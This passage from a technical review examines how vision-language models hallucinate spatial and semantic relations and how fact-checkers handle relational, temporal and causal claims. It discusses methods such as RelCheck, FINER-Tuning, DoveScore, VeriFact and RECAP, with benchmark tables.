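| AMBER, relations | 58.4% → 71.8% | 17% → 42% | 41% → 30% |

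The model rejected more false claims on the first three sets. On the other two, where accuracy rose most, it rejected fewer false claims and improved only by accepting more true ones. At least 72% of the R-Bench claims about marked objects are true, so a model that always answered "yes" would do about as well on them as the improved model.

The gains on spatial relations varied widely between tests. On MMRel's questions about positions, the method raised the accuracy of four models by 2 to 4 points, to between 54% and 57%, still close to chance. On R-Bench, the same models gained 1 to 2 points on questions about the whole image and 8 to 14 points on questions about marked objects. Qin and colleagues report only accuracy for these spatial questions, so it isn't clear whether the models rejected more false claims. The method also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE by 0.7 to 1.6 points, about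 as much as methods designed for objects did.

Gong and colleagues followed the method's published description to retest it on Reefknot. It raised the scores of three models by at most about one point, as did two other methods designed for relations and six general ones. But they were comparing these methods with their own, and their version of the retested method may differ from the original.

Their own method builds on the observation that a model's attention tends to stay on the same image regions when it describes a relation wrongly. To test whether this causes errors, they made LLaVA-1.5 carry its attention over from one word to the next. Its Reefknot score fell from 64.4 to 47.7, compared with 55.9 when its attention was equally concentrated but not carried over. The method therefore strengthens image patches that are attracting new attention and weakens those that have received most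 of it for some time.

The method, which was designed for relations, raised Reefknot scores on yes-or-no questions by 2.7 to 2.8 points in three models. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE, which tests claims about objects, by 7.2 points, so it helped more with objects than with relations on these tests. But on Hal-Eval, the same model improved by 5.1 points on relations and by less on objects, attributes and events.

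### Correcting answers afterwards

Another approach leaves the model alone and corrects its answers. Woodpecker, an earlier method, uses an object detector and questions about the image to check the objects and attributes that an answer mentions, and a language model then rewrites the answer. Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026), in *RelCheck*, add two sources of evidence about relations:

- a separate program looks at the image and produces scene-graph triples, such as (cat, wearing, hat);
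- simple rules compare the boxes that the detector draws around objects. If the centre of one box is clearly to the left of another, the first object is to the left of the second.

GPT-5.4 then receives all the evidence, with instructions on which source to trust when sources conflict, and makes small corrections. The researchers tested this on answers by LLaVA v1 13B, using 30 images for each of four subtasks from MME, a broad test of vision-language models. Each image has one question whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of images on which both answers were right.

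| Subtask | LLaVA alone | With a Woodpecker-style checker | With RelCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 76.7% (53.3%) | 95.0% (90.0%) | 98.3% (96.7%) |
| Count | 51.7% (6.7%) | 76.7% (70.0%) | 76.7% (70.0%) |
| Position | 50.0% (0%) | 66.7% (36.7%) | 75.0% (60.0%) |
| Colour | 51.7% (3.3%) | 83.3% (66.7%) | 83.3% (70.0%) |

The object checker alone transfers fairly well to relations. It raised accuracy by 17 points on position, almost as much as on existence. RelCheck raised accuracy on position further, helped slightly with existence and colour, and made no difference to counting. On POPE, RelCheck was 0.6 to 1.4 points more accurate than the object checker.

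The test is too small to show how much the relational evidence helps. On the 60 position questions, RelCheck was right and the object checker was wrong 13 times, and the reverse happened 8 times. If the two checkers were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time.

Patil and colleagues also compared the full system with a version that used GPT-5.4 but had no relational evidence. The difference between the two was statistically significant across all four subtasks (p = 0.025). But when they added only the box rules to the version without relational evidence, more than half of the improvement came from questions about existence and colour. The rules had produced evidence for 5 of those 120 questions, so other variation in the corrections probably contributed to the improvement.

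MME's position questions cover only left and right, which suit the box rules. Flat boxes can't show which object is in front, so RelCheck prompts GPT-5.4 to ignore them for "in front of" and "behind". The triples can help correct descriptions of actions, as when LLaVA described a cat as "holding" a hat that it was wearing, but the paper gives only examples of this, not an error rate. The system also can't compare the positions of objects that the detector misses.

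### Training on false relational claims

Xiao and colleagues' own remedy, FINER-Tuning, trains a model to reject questions that are wrong in one detail. It creates the training data in three steps:

1. A language model, Phi-4, reads a long caption and extracts a phrase about several objects, the attributes of one object or its relations. One phrase describes a car that reflects trees and is in front of a pedestrian.
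2. Phi-4 changes one element, for example "in front of" to "behind".
3. A template turns both phrases into questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. If the question asks whether the car is behind the pedestrian, the right answer is that it isn't, but that there is a car in front of the pedestrian. The wrong answer is "yes".

Some training questions follow a different pattern, such as "What reflects the trees that are planted in countryside fields?" when the trees are in a city. The model then learns by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards it for preferring the right answer to the wrong one. Let m be the log-probability that the model gives the right answer minus the log-probability that it gives the wrong one, and m₀ the same difference before training. The training loss is

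L = −log σ(0.1(m − m₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The loss falls as the model favours the right answer more strongly than it did before. The table shows scores on FINER-CompreCap before and after training.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 25.3% → 48.4% | 13.0% → 38.4% | 7.6% → 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2% → 71.4% | 62.5% → 67.0% | 30.1% → 38.3% |
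| InternVL-3.5-8B | 75.0% → 77.1% | 72.5% → 78.9% | 49.8% → 64.1% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 74.5% → 80.0% | 68.1% → 78.9% | 47.0% → 71.2% |

InternVL-3.5-14B gained 5.5 points on objects, 10.8 on attributes and 24.2 on relations. Relations had more room to improve, but training also eliminated a larger share of the model's failures on relations (46%) than on attributes (34%) or objects (22%). For LLaVA-1.6, the weakest of the four models, the order was reversed, and training eliminated 18% of failures on relations and 31% on objects.

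Much of InternVL's gain on relations may be specific to this kind of question. One of the five training templates has the same wording as the test, although the images come from different collections. After training, the 14B model's accuracy fell slightly on AMBER's relation questions, from 81.9% to 81.5%, and rose from 60.7% to 63.1% on CRPE's questions about the relation itself. LLaVA-1.6 gained 20.1 points on AMBER's relation questions but lost 0.9 on CRPE's.

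### Do relations resist training, or did the training leave them out?

If a remedy for objects fails on relations, relations may be harder to learn, or the training may not have included them. Xiao and colleagues provide the most direct test by training InternVL-3.5-8B on each kind of question separately. They used 160,000 examples each time, so only the content differed.

| Training questions | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
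|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 71.9% | 49.8% |
| Objects only | 78.8% | 76.4% | 54.2% |
| Attributes only | 71.3% | 76.7% | 56.8% |
| Relations only | 69.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| All kinds | 76.5% | 78.3% | 64.1% |

Training on objects raised the relation score by 4.4 points, about a quarter of the 16.9-point gain from training on relations. Training on relations lowered the object score by 5 points. These results favour the explanation that earlier training left relations out. The success of Pangea's verb examples and Nie and colleagues' large gains from fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on positions also favour it.

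The training method also matters, and including true questions seems to matter more for relations than for objects. When Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL-3.5-8B with DPO on false questions only, it scored 52.4% on relations, compared with 64.1% when they included true questions too. For objects, the difference was less than a point. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers to both true and false questions raised the relation score to 55.2% but cut the object score to 37.5%.

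Adding relations to the data doesn't help if the training objective does little to reward learning them. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's CLIP models still couldn't tell left from right even when every caption stated a relation. DPO on pairs of answers that differ in one relation rewards learning relations much more strongly. But a model could still learn to choose the more plausible answer without checking the image, because Phi-4 wrote the false phrases without seeing the images.

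## Do checkers need different methods for relational claims?

Checkers need different methods for links between separate facts, because the usual way of checking a long text splits it into short statements, which can remove the words that show what came first or what caused what. For a relation within a single statement, such as "the dog is under the bench", special methods help weaker models, but there is little evidence that strong checkers need them.

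### Checking one fact at a time

The standard method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that a checker can test separately.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "they" with "the crane drivers".
3. A checker compares each fact with the source text or with evidence from a search.
4. The method reports the share of facts that the evidence supports.

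Checking each atomic fact separately locates the errors in a long answer. It works for many relational claims because an atomic fact is often a triple, meaning two items and the relation between them. For example, "The strike delayed a grain shipment" links two events, and a checker can look it up like any other fact. The method is less reliable when the two related items are split into different facts.

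In the news item about the port of Eastmere, wage talks collapsed two days before the crane drivers' strike. Suppose a model summarises it as "Crane drivers began a strike on Monday. Because of this, wage talks collapsed. The strike delayed a grain shipment." The first step might produce these facts:

- Crane drivers began a strike on Monday.
- Wage talks collapsed.
- The strike delayed a grain shipment.

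All three are true, so the summary scores 100%, even though it presents the strike as the cause of something that happened earlier. The split removed "because of this", which contained the error. The same would happen with "then", or with no linking word, since readers usually assume that events happened in the order they are told.

If the split keeps the link as a separate fact, the checker can catch a false link, but the error barely lowers the score. Twenty true facts and one false link still score 20/21, or about 95%.

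Checking every possible link takes a lot of work. A text with n facts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 facts make 190 pairs. There are twice as many possible causal claims, because either fact in a pair could be the cause of the other. Checking every pair also produces false alarms. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of pairs would raise about four in a 20-fact text with no errors.

### True statements in a misleading order

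*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test of this weakness. Each of its 1,303 items has a long source text, either a television transcript or a literary text, and an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a fluent new summary, adding one event at a time in the shuffled order.

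In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later leaves him and goes out with John. The misleading version contains only events that happened, but it puts her going out with John first, so that this seems to have provoked the violence.

The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events change order. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs. The easiest version reverses 36 to 40 of them, and the hardest only 3 to 6. Two annotators read 200 of the misleading summaries and judged that, at every level of difficulty, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original and at least 98% kept its events intact.

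The researchers measured performance with AUC, the chance that a checker scores a random accurate summary higher than a random misleading one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect checker gets 100%.

| Checker | What it scores | Easiest | Hardest | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic facts | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
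| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole text | 61.1% | 54.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic facts and their order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

The three GPT-4o-mini rows are the most informative because they use the same model. It averages 64.2% when it reads the whole summary and 50.5% when it checks atomic facts, so splitting the text removes all of its ability to detect these errors. This is expected, since the atomic facts are true. But the whole-summary score is also poor, so keeping the text in one piece isn't enough.

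DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates event facts, such as a resignation, from descriptive facts that have no place in a sequence, such as "octopuses have three hearts". It checks every fact and then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary. The order score is

O = 1 − (pairs of events in a different order) / (all pairs of events).

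If E is the share of event facts that are right, D the share of descriptive facts that are right, and α the share of all facts that describe events, then

DoveScore = αEO + (1 − α)D.

In the false Eastmere summary, all three events are right, but one of the three pairs is in the wrong order. O is therefore 2/3, and the score falls from 100% to 67%. DoveScore avoids 190 separate comparisons by having a language model sort the whole list at once.

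DoveScore recovers the performance lost by splitting, but it beats reading the whole text by only one point and does slightly worse on the hardest items. It also checks the order of events but not whether one caused another. Suppose a storm passed the port before the shipment was late but didn't cause the delay. A summary that attributes the delay to the storm still has the events in the right order, so DoveScore would miss the error unless the split preserved the causal claim.

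MontageLie shows that checkers can miss errors in the order of events, but it doesn't measure how often such errors occur in models' ordinary answers, because a program shuffled the events on purpose. The checkers it tested are also old now. Whole-text scores rose from 50.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 63.5% for the largest, so current models may do much better.

### How many links a split loses

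Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, instead studied answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to real users' questions. They used SAFE, an existing fact-checking method, to split the answers into 451 facts, which four annotators examined.

They found that 12.7% of the facts were incomplete. For example, one answer claimed that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE dropped the condition, which turned a hypothetical claim into a forecast. About half of the incomplete facts (51%) had lost a condition, 38% had an ambiguous name or concept, and 6% were comparisons that no longer mentioned one of the things compared.

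Splitting answers into facts also left out some links entirely. On average, 24.5 facts were extracted from each answer and 1.24 were missed. The missed facts stated a temporal order, a cause or a condition. In the answer about gold, for example, the word "making" signalled a causal link that none of SAFE's facts included.

An answer with 24.5 facts has almost 290 pairs, so only a tiny share of the possible links are both stated in the text and lost in the split. Looking for those few makes more sense than checking every pair, but it would hardly change the overall score. Even if all the extracted facts were true and all the missing links false, adding the links would lower the average score only from 100% to about 95%. The annotators also didn't count how many of the missing links were false, so the study doesn't show how many errors checkers overlook because links are lost.

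### Repairing the split

VeriFact, the method that the researchers propose, keeps the standard steps but adds a repair stage:

1. A program finds words in the original answer that none of the extracted facts contain, such as "making".
2. Three language models judge whether those words express a missing temporal, causal or conditional link. They also look for incomplete facts.
3. A model adds each missing link as a new fact and restores the context of incomplete ones.
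4. A checker tests all the facts against search results.

A problem counts if any of the three models flags it. Individually, the models agreed poorly with the annotators (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but together they found 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. False alarms matter less at this stage because rewriting a complete fact usually does no harm. The repair stage reduced the number of missing facts by only 37%.

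VeriFact would probably catch few of MontageLie's misleading summaries. It looks for leftover words, but those summaries mislead through the order of their sentences and contain few linking words for it to find.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, address a different loss of context. Suppose an answer wrongly says that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Evidence about another Ann Jansson could make this appear true. The checker would then miss a false link between a real person and a real event, because the name alone doesn't identify the person.

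Their solution is a "molecular" fact, which includes just enough context to have one clear meaning. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough. Adding her birth date and club would also identify her, but a page that confirmed the rest of the claim might not support it if it left out her birth date. When several versions are equally clear, Gunjal and Durrett therefore prefer the one that the most documents would support.

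They also measured the harm from adding too much context. They took long ChatGPT answers, added context to the atomic facts, and generated evidence that supported the original fact but left at least one added detail unsupported. With a simple instruction to add context, 13.4% of the facts changed from supported to unsupported. With SAFE's more restrictive instruction, 3.9% did. People judged that 72.5% of the changed facts under the simple instruction and 43.8% under SAFE's did contain too much context, or about 10% and 2% of all facts.

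The same trade-off applies to restored links. If "wage talks collapsed because of the strike" fails a check, the result doesn't show whether the collapse, the strike or the link between them is false. Keeping the two events as separate facts and adding the link as a third solves this but requires more checks.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) also keeps atomic facts but doesn't judge them in isolation. It estimates how strongly the facts and the retrieved passages support or contradict one another, and combines these estimates into a joint probability distribution. This gives each fact a probability based on all the evidence, which is useful when sources disagree. But support and contradiction are logical links, not temporal or causal ones. The three facts from the Eastmere summary are true and don't contradict one another, so *FactReasoner* would still rate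 them all as probable.

### Testing a spatial claim against its opposite

A relation in an image usually fits within one short claim, so splitting isn't the problem. But vision-language models can be confident about false relations, so the simplest check, rejecting low-confidence answers, can miss these errors.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, test each answer by asking the same model about the opposite relation. For a question q, let

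m(q) = log p(yes | q) − log p(no | q),

which is positive if the model favours "yes". If the model agreed that the dog is left of the cat, its evidence score is

m(left of) − m(right of).

Suppose the value is 2 for the claim that the dog is left of the cat and 3 for the claim that it is on the right. The first value shows fairly high confidence, but the score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer looks unreliable. The subtraction also cancels much of any general bias towards "yes". If the model answered "no", RECAP counts either a low value for the claim or a high value for its opposite as evidence for that answer, because a dog that isn't left of the cat isn't necessarily on the right.

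RECAP uses a fifth of the labelled images as calibration data to set the threshold for rejecting answers and to determine whether the model's ordinary confidence should also count. It needs about five queries per answer, compared with two for confidence alone. It runs only the model under test and leaves the answer unchanged, whereas RelCheck corrects answers with evidence from other programs.

The researchers tested RECAP on 1,249 statements about ordinary photographs in the VSR test and 3,280 statements about controlled photographs in What'sUp. The table shows how many false claims the models still accepted after each method removed about 20% of the answers.

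| Model | Test | Confidence | RECAP | Classifier using confidence and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VSR | 16.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | What'sUp | 23.6% | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | VSR | 94.6% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | What'sUp | 82.8% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VSR | 72.5% | 54.6% | 58.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | What'sUp | 75.8% | 58.0% | 59.6% |

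RECAP beats confidence in every row, by 2 to 18 points. InternVL's remaining error rates are high, but the fixed 20% limit on rejections explains much of this. InternVL wrongly accepted a relation in 58.8% of all What'sUp statements, so even if every rejected answer had been one of these errors, only about 51.5% of the remaining answers would have been right. With RECAP, 51.4% were right. RECAP therefore ranks the answers very well, and a user who could reject more of them would benefit more.

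The last column, which is less favourable to a method designed for relations, shows a classifier that learns from the same calibration data but receives only the model's confidence and its "yes" or "no" answer. The classifier does better than RECAP for Qwen, the strongest model, and only 0.5 to 4.2 points worse for the other two. On What'sUp, "no" is the right answer about three quarters of the time, so the classifier can gain a lot by treating "yes" answers as less likely to be correct. This advantage might disappear on a test with a different mix of answers, whereas RECAP's rule is the same for every test.

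RECAP's benefit also depends on the relation. The researchers set the threshold using two kinds of relation and tested it on the third. Each cell in the next table shows the share of false claims accepted, first with confidence alone and then with RECAP.

| Relation in What'sUp | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 24.0% → 12.3% | 93.9% → 71.2% | 64.1% → 44.1% |
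| Above, below or on | 31.5% → 30.5% | 57.1% → 51.2% | 85.4% → 75.7% |
| In front or behind | 11.1% → 15.4% | 99.4% → 93.1% | 89.2% → 63.9% |

These changes are only a rough guide, because the share of answers that each method kept ranged from 52% to 94%. But even when both methods kept 80% of Qwen's answers about depth, false acceptances rose from 16.5% with confidence to 27.3% with evidence from opposites. Using opposites works best when a relation and its opposite clearly exclude each other. "In front of" and "behind" depend more on viewpoint, and one object may partly hide the other, so both answers become less reliable.

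RECAP also can't correct a consistent mistake. A model that misperceives the dog's position may support the wrong relation, reject the right one, and still get a high evidence score. Using a different model to collect the evidence didn't solve this. Evidence from Qwen separated InternVL's false acceptances from its other answers with an AUC of 85%, compared with 94% for InternVL's own evidence.

### Right answers without the right relations

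A checker that looks only at the final answer may pass a model that never used the relation. One question in Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues' *SpatialChain* (2026) asks about kittens on the right-hand side of the bread that is to the right of a knife. The photograph contains no kittens, so a model can correctly answer "no" without finding the knife or the bread.

SpatialChain has 899 test questions about photographs with scene graphs. Nine models that can reason before answering wrote out their reasoning and answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the reasoning with the scene graph and scored how well the evidence supported it, from 0 to 1. The "shortcut rate" is the share of correct answers whose reasoning scored 0.5 or less. The researchers repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6.

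| Model | Accuracy | Shortcut rate, Claude as judge | Shortcut rate, GPT-5.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3% | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3% | 45.3% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 39.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 26.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 24.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 22.2% | 46.6% |

Accuracy doesn't measure how well a model's written reasoning supports its answers. InternVL3.5-4B is nine points more accurate than GPT-5.4 but has a far higher shortcut rate.

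However, the word "shortcut" overstates what the scores show. The judge's instructions define 0.5 as mostly grounded reasoning with weak or missing support in some step. When the cutoff is 0.4 instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate falls from 39.0% to 0.9%, and seven of the nine models have rates below 3%. The other two, both InternVL models, have rates of 14% and 30%. Most of the other "shortcuts" are thin explanations, such as repeating the question as a statement, and a model that gives one may have seen the relation without describing it.

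People also find this hard to judge. When pairs of annotators scored 198 answers for quality of evidence, their scores had a correlation of 0.44. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with those of individual annotators. The choice of judge changes the rates a lot, as it did in Tri-HE, though both judges rank the models similarly.

The test can't show which relations need the most checking, because left or right is the first relation in 641 of the questions and no other relation comes first in more than 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 76.3% of the "left" questions and 82.8% of the "right" ones, and GPT-5.4 correctly answered 69.0% and 74.8%.

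The models' average accuracy was about two points higher on questions that chain several relations than on questions with one. Sousa and colleagues conclude that seeing each relation is harder than combining them. But some chained questions, such as the one about kittens, don't require every relation in the chain, and the models could write out their steps.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on reasoning based on scene graphs. Its accuracy rose by 6 points, and its shortcut rate fell under both judges. But the same training made the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B 3 and 7 points worse on two other spatial tests. After training, it began every answer with the same phrase and wrote much less, so it may have learned the style of the explanations more than how to check relations.

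### Reading truth from a model's internal state

A truth probe predicts whether the statement a model is reading is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained simple probes on short statements and tested them on other topics. Some statements placed a city in a country, and others compared two numbers. The probes often worked on topics they hadn't seen, and worked better after training on statements together with their opposites, such as "larger than" and "smaller than".

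This is encouraging for relational claims, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on claims about single entities works on relations, because "The city of Paris is in France" already links two entities. A better test would be to train a probe on claims such as "there is a dog" and apply it to claims such as "the dog is under the bench".

Later work leaves this question open. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and on question answering, though not every model represented truth consistently. These tests varied the logical form of the statements or the task, but didn't compare claims about single entities with relational claims. A probe applied to one atomic fact at a time would miss a false link between two true facts, just as an ordinary checker does.

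### The case for better general checkers

Special methods for relational claims help less if most checking errors have other causes. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors of a fact-checker based on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. The study used 293 claims from three existing tests and recorded which evidence reached the model.

They first gave the checker small collections of passages that contained the evidence it needed. It wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly true or false, though it had all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself declined to decide. In the other 18, the model gave a definite verdict, but automatic rules designed to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it.

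One claim was that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then gave the verdict "supported". A rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because there was no supporting passage. Better handling of relations wouldn't have prevented this error.

The study also tested a method that follows relations explicitly. To check whether a company's founder was born in France, the method first looks up who founded the company, then looks up where that person was born. This lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points compared with a single search, mainly because the method often failed to finish and each failure counted as an error. It had 58 such failures, compared with 5 for the single search. A complicated checker can therefore fail more often, but the result doesn't show that following links is a bad idea.

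When the checker had to search full collections, including about 21 million Wikipedia passages, the accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 points. So finding evidence can matter a great deal, but the more elaborate search methods didn't recover the loss.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) also found that evidence makes a large difference. It tested six models on 1,738 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The models labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

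| Evidence given to the model | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages, including that passage | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

With the right passage, the open models came close to the commercial ones. But the best score was only 0.77, so good evidence doesn't make these checkers reliable. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supporting details. When they had the full page, the gap ranged from 4 to 12 points. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was 67% accurate on direct answers and 77% accurate on supporting details.

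Both studies support improving evidence and judgement before building special tools for relations. But neither reports separate results for relational claims, and both give the checker one claim at a time. They can't measure errors that arise when splitting an answer into claims loses a link between two facts. Niwa and colleagues used VeriFact's instructions to split the answers, so their general checkers already received claims with temporal, causal and comparative links restored.

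Their results also suggest that it is risky to let the checker read the whole answer instead. Adding the question and full answer sharply lowered the scores of all four open models. One of them labelled 54% of claims as supported when it had only the claim and the deciding passage, but 93% when it also had the question and answer. The open models seemed to treat the answer as evidence for its own claims. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected. For weaker checkers, writing each link out as a separate fact may therefore be safer, because they can test it without reading the answer.
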